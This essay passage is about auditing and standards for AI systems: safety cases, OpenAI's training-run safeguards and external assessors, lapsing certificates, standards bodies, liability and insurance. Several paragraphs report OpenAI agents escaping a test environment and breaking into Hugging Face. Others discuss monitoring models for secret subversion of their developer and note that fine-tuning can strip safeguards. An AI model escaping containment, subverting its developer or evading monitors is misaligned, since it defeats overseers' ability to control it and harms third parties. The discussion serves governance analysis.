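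In the market with 10 developers and 40 relying parties, suppose the evidence for a judgement costs $500,000 per developer, and each relying party spends $20,000 per system following the argument. Including $3 million to write the standard, the total is $16 million, compared with $20 million for separate checks. This saves $4 million, whereas an ordinary test and certificate would save $13.2 million. The $4 million saving disappears if following the argument costs $30,000. Most relying parties would therefore have to accept the verdict without working through the reasons.

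### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries were using safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people.

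*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to a developer of advanced AI into four categories. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

Take the claim that the triage assistant is safe enough to answer patients' messages overnight at one hospital for six months. No benchmark can settle this, because the answer depends on the hospital's staff and on what its patients would do otherwise. Suppose the hospital expects 1,000 emergencies among these messages, and a nurse will phone every patient whom the assistant doesn't send to hospital. With invented figures, the argument might look like this:

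| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant will miss about 100 of the 1,000 emergencies | It missed 10% in free-text tests on the hospital's past cases | Patients may write differently at night, or the model may have recognised the tests |
| The nurse will catch about 90 of those 100 | Nurses caught most of them in a two-week trial | Vague messages that mislead the assistant may come from patients who are also vague on the phone |
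| Ten delayed emergencies would be an improvement | The present telephone line delays about 30 | The line's records leave out patients who gave up waiting |
| The hospital will notice if things go wrong | Staff compare the assistant's advice with emergency admissions every week | Some patients will go to another hospital |

A reviewer can now see that the argument depends on how many missed emergencies the nurse catches. If she catches only half, 50 patients get care late and the assistant is worse than the telephone line. She has to catch more than 70% for the argument to work. A two-week trial would include only about eight missed emergencies, far too few to tell 90% from 70%, so the reviewer might ask for a longer trial. Another competent reviewer might approve the assistant for a month and watch the admissions closely. The standard doesn't settle which reviewer is right, but it requires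 both to write down their reasons, so the next hospital can check whether those reasons apply to its own nurses.

Apollo Research is now assessing a harder claim at OpenAI, that the company's models don't secretly work against it. The announcement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* breaks this into four smaller claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it when used inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

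How much weight a reviewer can give the other claims depends on the claim about detection. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would attempt subversion, and monitoring then finds nothing. That estimate should fall to about 2% if monitoring would expose 90% of such models, but only to about 15% if it would expose 30%. Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same clean record.

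### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

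The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is in a test before the run has to stop.

Under the proposal, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则：高级管理人员应有否决权*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

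All of these judges work for the company that wants to train the model. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes two employees who warned top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They did so months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously. A veto might have helped, but only if the person holding it had listened to those employees.

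Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He thought the full list would be far better than current practice but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, about relying on lists of risks, because people can address every risk listed and still be caught out by one they never thought of.

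By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage. Some of the evidence for such a review is concrete, such as the test reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

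OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to that incident, so the replay mostly shows that the system would catch the same thing again. A real escape in September was a better test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Leaving the method to the auditor

An outside auditor has less reason than the head of research to want a training run to go ahead. Brundage and colleagues would have every audit follow the same steps but let the auditor choose the methods, define the pass criteria and change the scope when something unexpected turns up. An auditor who noticed that most of the triage assistant's errors involved asthma could spend the rest of the week on asthma, whereas a laboratory with a fixed test would have to work through the remaining vignettes. The vendor would also find it harder to prepare for a test that the auditor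 hasn't chosen yet.

The drawback is that results become harder to compare, since one vendor may pass only because its auditor never thought of asthma. Vendors may then look for auditors who are likely to miss such problems. Brundage and colleagues would discourage this with standard terms of engagement and with waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies. They would also automate procedures and make them repeatable where possible, which limits how much auditors' methods differ.

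A developer can limit an auditor's discretion without dictating the verdict. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the material these firms may see includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is much more than the black-box access most evaluators had at the end of 2025. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to.

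OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. Each of the four assessors has different terms, so anyone who compares their reports has to know what each was allowed to see. A standard for access and reporting would remove that work, even if the four kept using completely different methods.

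### Certificates that lapse

A favourable verdict applies to the system as the judges examined it, but the developer may change that system the following week. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would periodically re-examine things that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change every day.

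The approval for overnight triage might lapse if the vendor replaced the underlying model or the nurse started taking more than an hour to phone patients. The hospital can time its own nurse, but it relies on the vendor to tell it when the model has been replaced.

Nobody has settled how large a change has to be before it counts as material. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this means a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the law. Often the provider can only learn whether an update affects compliance by carrying out the new assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* raises a similar difficulty. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its safety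 report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It also reconsiders the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

A numerical threshold would be easier to apply. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use one to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model. The rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. This may be a sensible way to assign legal duties, but it would be a poor guide to safety, because a far smaller modification can break a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) shows that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less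 than $0.20, was enough to do so.

Treating every update as material would be expensive. If 10 developers update their systems monthly and pay $300,000 for a full test each time, testing costs $36 million a year. If they instead run a $10,000 sample of the tests after each update and a full test twice a year, the total is $7.2 million.

Testers have to compare the sample results with those of the version that last passed the full test. Suppose the sample can only reveal a drop of 4 points or more, and a system loses 1 point a month. Testers who compared each version with the previous month's would never detect the decline, even though the system would be 6 points worse after six months.

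Developers could also agree on a measurement for deciding when to make a new judgement. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a shared capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

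A flawed proxy does less damage as a trigger for human review than as a pass mark. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

### Who should write which standards

Formal bodies such as ISO have a lot of experience writing procedures. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about how well these bodies could handle advanced AI, using fairness in language models as the test case. They deliberately chose people with different positions, including members of standards committees, people in competing industry groups, and users of standards in companies and governments. One interviewee complained that some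 standards writers think ISO should deal with every problem they come across. Choosing interviewees this way brings out a range of views but can't show how common each one is.

The interviewees generally respected the formal bodies' procedures but were less confident that companies would use the resulting standards. Some companies had adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but uptake of most AI standards was low, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish so many overlapping documents.

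They also doubted that technical committees could settle moral questions. One mentioned the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination, and said that a system following a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. The rule's result also depends on who is compared. In the earlier hiring example, the shortlist fails if all applicants are counted, because women's selection rate is half of men's, but passes if only qualified applicants are counted.

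Outsiders find it hard to take part in the committees. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable there. Another said that large technology companies pay people generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent. Attempts to include more people sometimes slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

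Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" subjects, where good practice is well established, and write mostly process and management standards. Industry consortia and government AI institutes would handle "leading-edge" subjects, such as tests for new models. For example, a formal standard could require a vendor to test for bias and justify its choice of test, while MLCommons updated the tests.

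Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace the formal standards bodies, as largely happened with internet standards. But companies need common internet protocols for their products to work together, and have less reason to agree on rules that protect other people. They also doubted that faster procedures would help enough, and worried that these could weaken the consensus that makes formal standards credible.

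I think this division of labour is sensible for test methods, which become outdated quickly. It suits fairness less well, because people have argued for decades about what counts as fair selection without agreeing. Waiting won't make fairness settled enough to codify, but a formal body can still require a company to state which definition it uses and defend that choice.

The faster organisations also have interests of their own. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with its largest rivals on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they planned to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the body could set auditor qualifications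 and rules for reporting incidents, and describes fears that it could keep out competitors, particularly developers of open models. Hospitals might get a usable procedure sooner this way, but the companies under audit would help decide who may audit them.

### Comfort or knowledge

*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gives a hospital reason to distrust any of these procedures. It describes how auditing spread through British life, including hospitals and universities, and argues that it could become a ritual that reassured people without informing them. When the work itself was hard to check, auditors checked the organisation's internal controls instead, and organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. When an audit failed, people tended to demand more auditing without asking whether auditing worked.

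Safety cases can become rituals too. In September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, and preparing it had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

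Research on surgical checklists suggests that similar procedures can be much more useful in some places than in others. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals that adopted checklists while the province was promoting them. Their death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so the contrast may have several causes. One may be that some staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to start.

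There is stronger evidence that independent checks make audits useful. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when they no longer depended on the factories for payment and engineers repeated some of their measurements. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes another experiment, in Indonesia, that raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost. Missing spending was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages chosen for audits.

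Nobody can take a sample like that from a model to find out whether it would subvert its developer. No known study has examined whether developers that write safety cases have fewer accidents than those that don't. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent research on audit quality.

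One useful experiment would be to give reviewers 20 safety cases, after planting a serious flaw in ten of them. Suppose the reviewers approve nine of the sound cases and two of the flawed ones. A case they approve then has an 18% chance of being flawed, compared with 50% before the review. If they instead approve all the sound cases and nine of the flawed ones, the chance falls only to 47%, so their approval is reassuring but provides little evidence that a case is sound. The experiment would cover only flaws that researchers know how to plant, but no one has yet published even that much about AI safety cases.

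### Liability and insurance

A government could make companies pay for the harm they cause instead of specifying either the property or the procedure. A vendor that expects to pay $5 million for each serious fault has a reason to prevent faults in whatever way costs least. Nobody has to define "safe" in advance, and the courts get involved only after something goes wrong.

If each claim costs $1 million in lawyers and experts, three claims cost $3 million, while the shared standard costs $6.8 million in the market with 10 developers and 40 relying parties. The standard is cheaper if there are seven or more claims, assuming it prevents as many faults as liability does.

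Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has an advantage when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, which is usually true of AI developers. It works badly when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue.

Someone who stays at home on the triage assistant's bad advice and becomes seriously ill may never learn that the advice was bad. If patients can trace only one in four serious faults to the assistant, a fault that causes $5 million in harm costs the vendor $1.25 million on average, so the vendor has no financial reason to spend $2 million to prevent it.

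Losses larger than a company can pay cause a different problem. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent an average of $250 million in damage a year, but it would save the company only $50 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, the company is better off without it. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction for accidents in training. He would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but thinks unlimited damage might be very different.

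Liability is therefore a good substitute for a standard when mistakes are small and easy to trace, such as a billing assistant's invoice errors. It works poorly for the theft of a frontier model's weights, because the losses could exceed the developer's assets and later victims may never find out which model the attackers used. Even a court may need a check of the system itself. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its guardrails. If the court agreed, someone would have to decide what approval required.

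Insurance can cover losses that one company couldn't pay alone, and a lower premium can reward a careful vendor before anyone gets hurt. But the insurer has to know which vendors are careful. Suppose one vendor has a 1% chance of a $5 million loss each year and another has a 3% chance, so their expected annual losses are $50,000 and $150,000. The careful vendor has a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss, but the careless one still has a 74% chance, so a clean record doesn't distinguish them well. Both will have replaced their products several times by then.

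If the insurer charges both vendors $100,000, it gives neither a reason to be more careful. To set a better price, it has to examine their systems or rely on someone who has. It can also refuse to cover AI at all. Some insurers have sought permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide those requests quickly. They also recommend that governments require the frontier developers they buy from to have explicit cover for AI risks.
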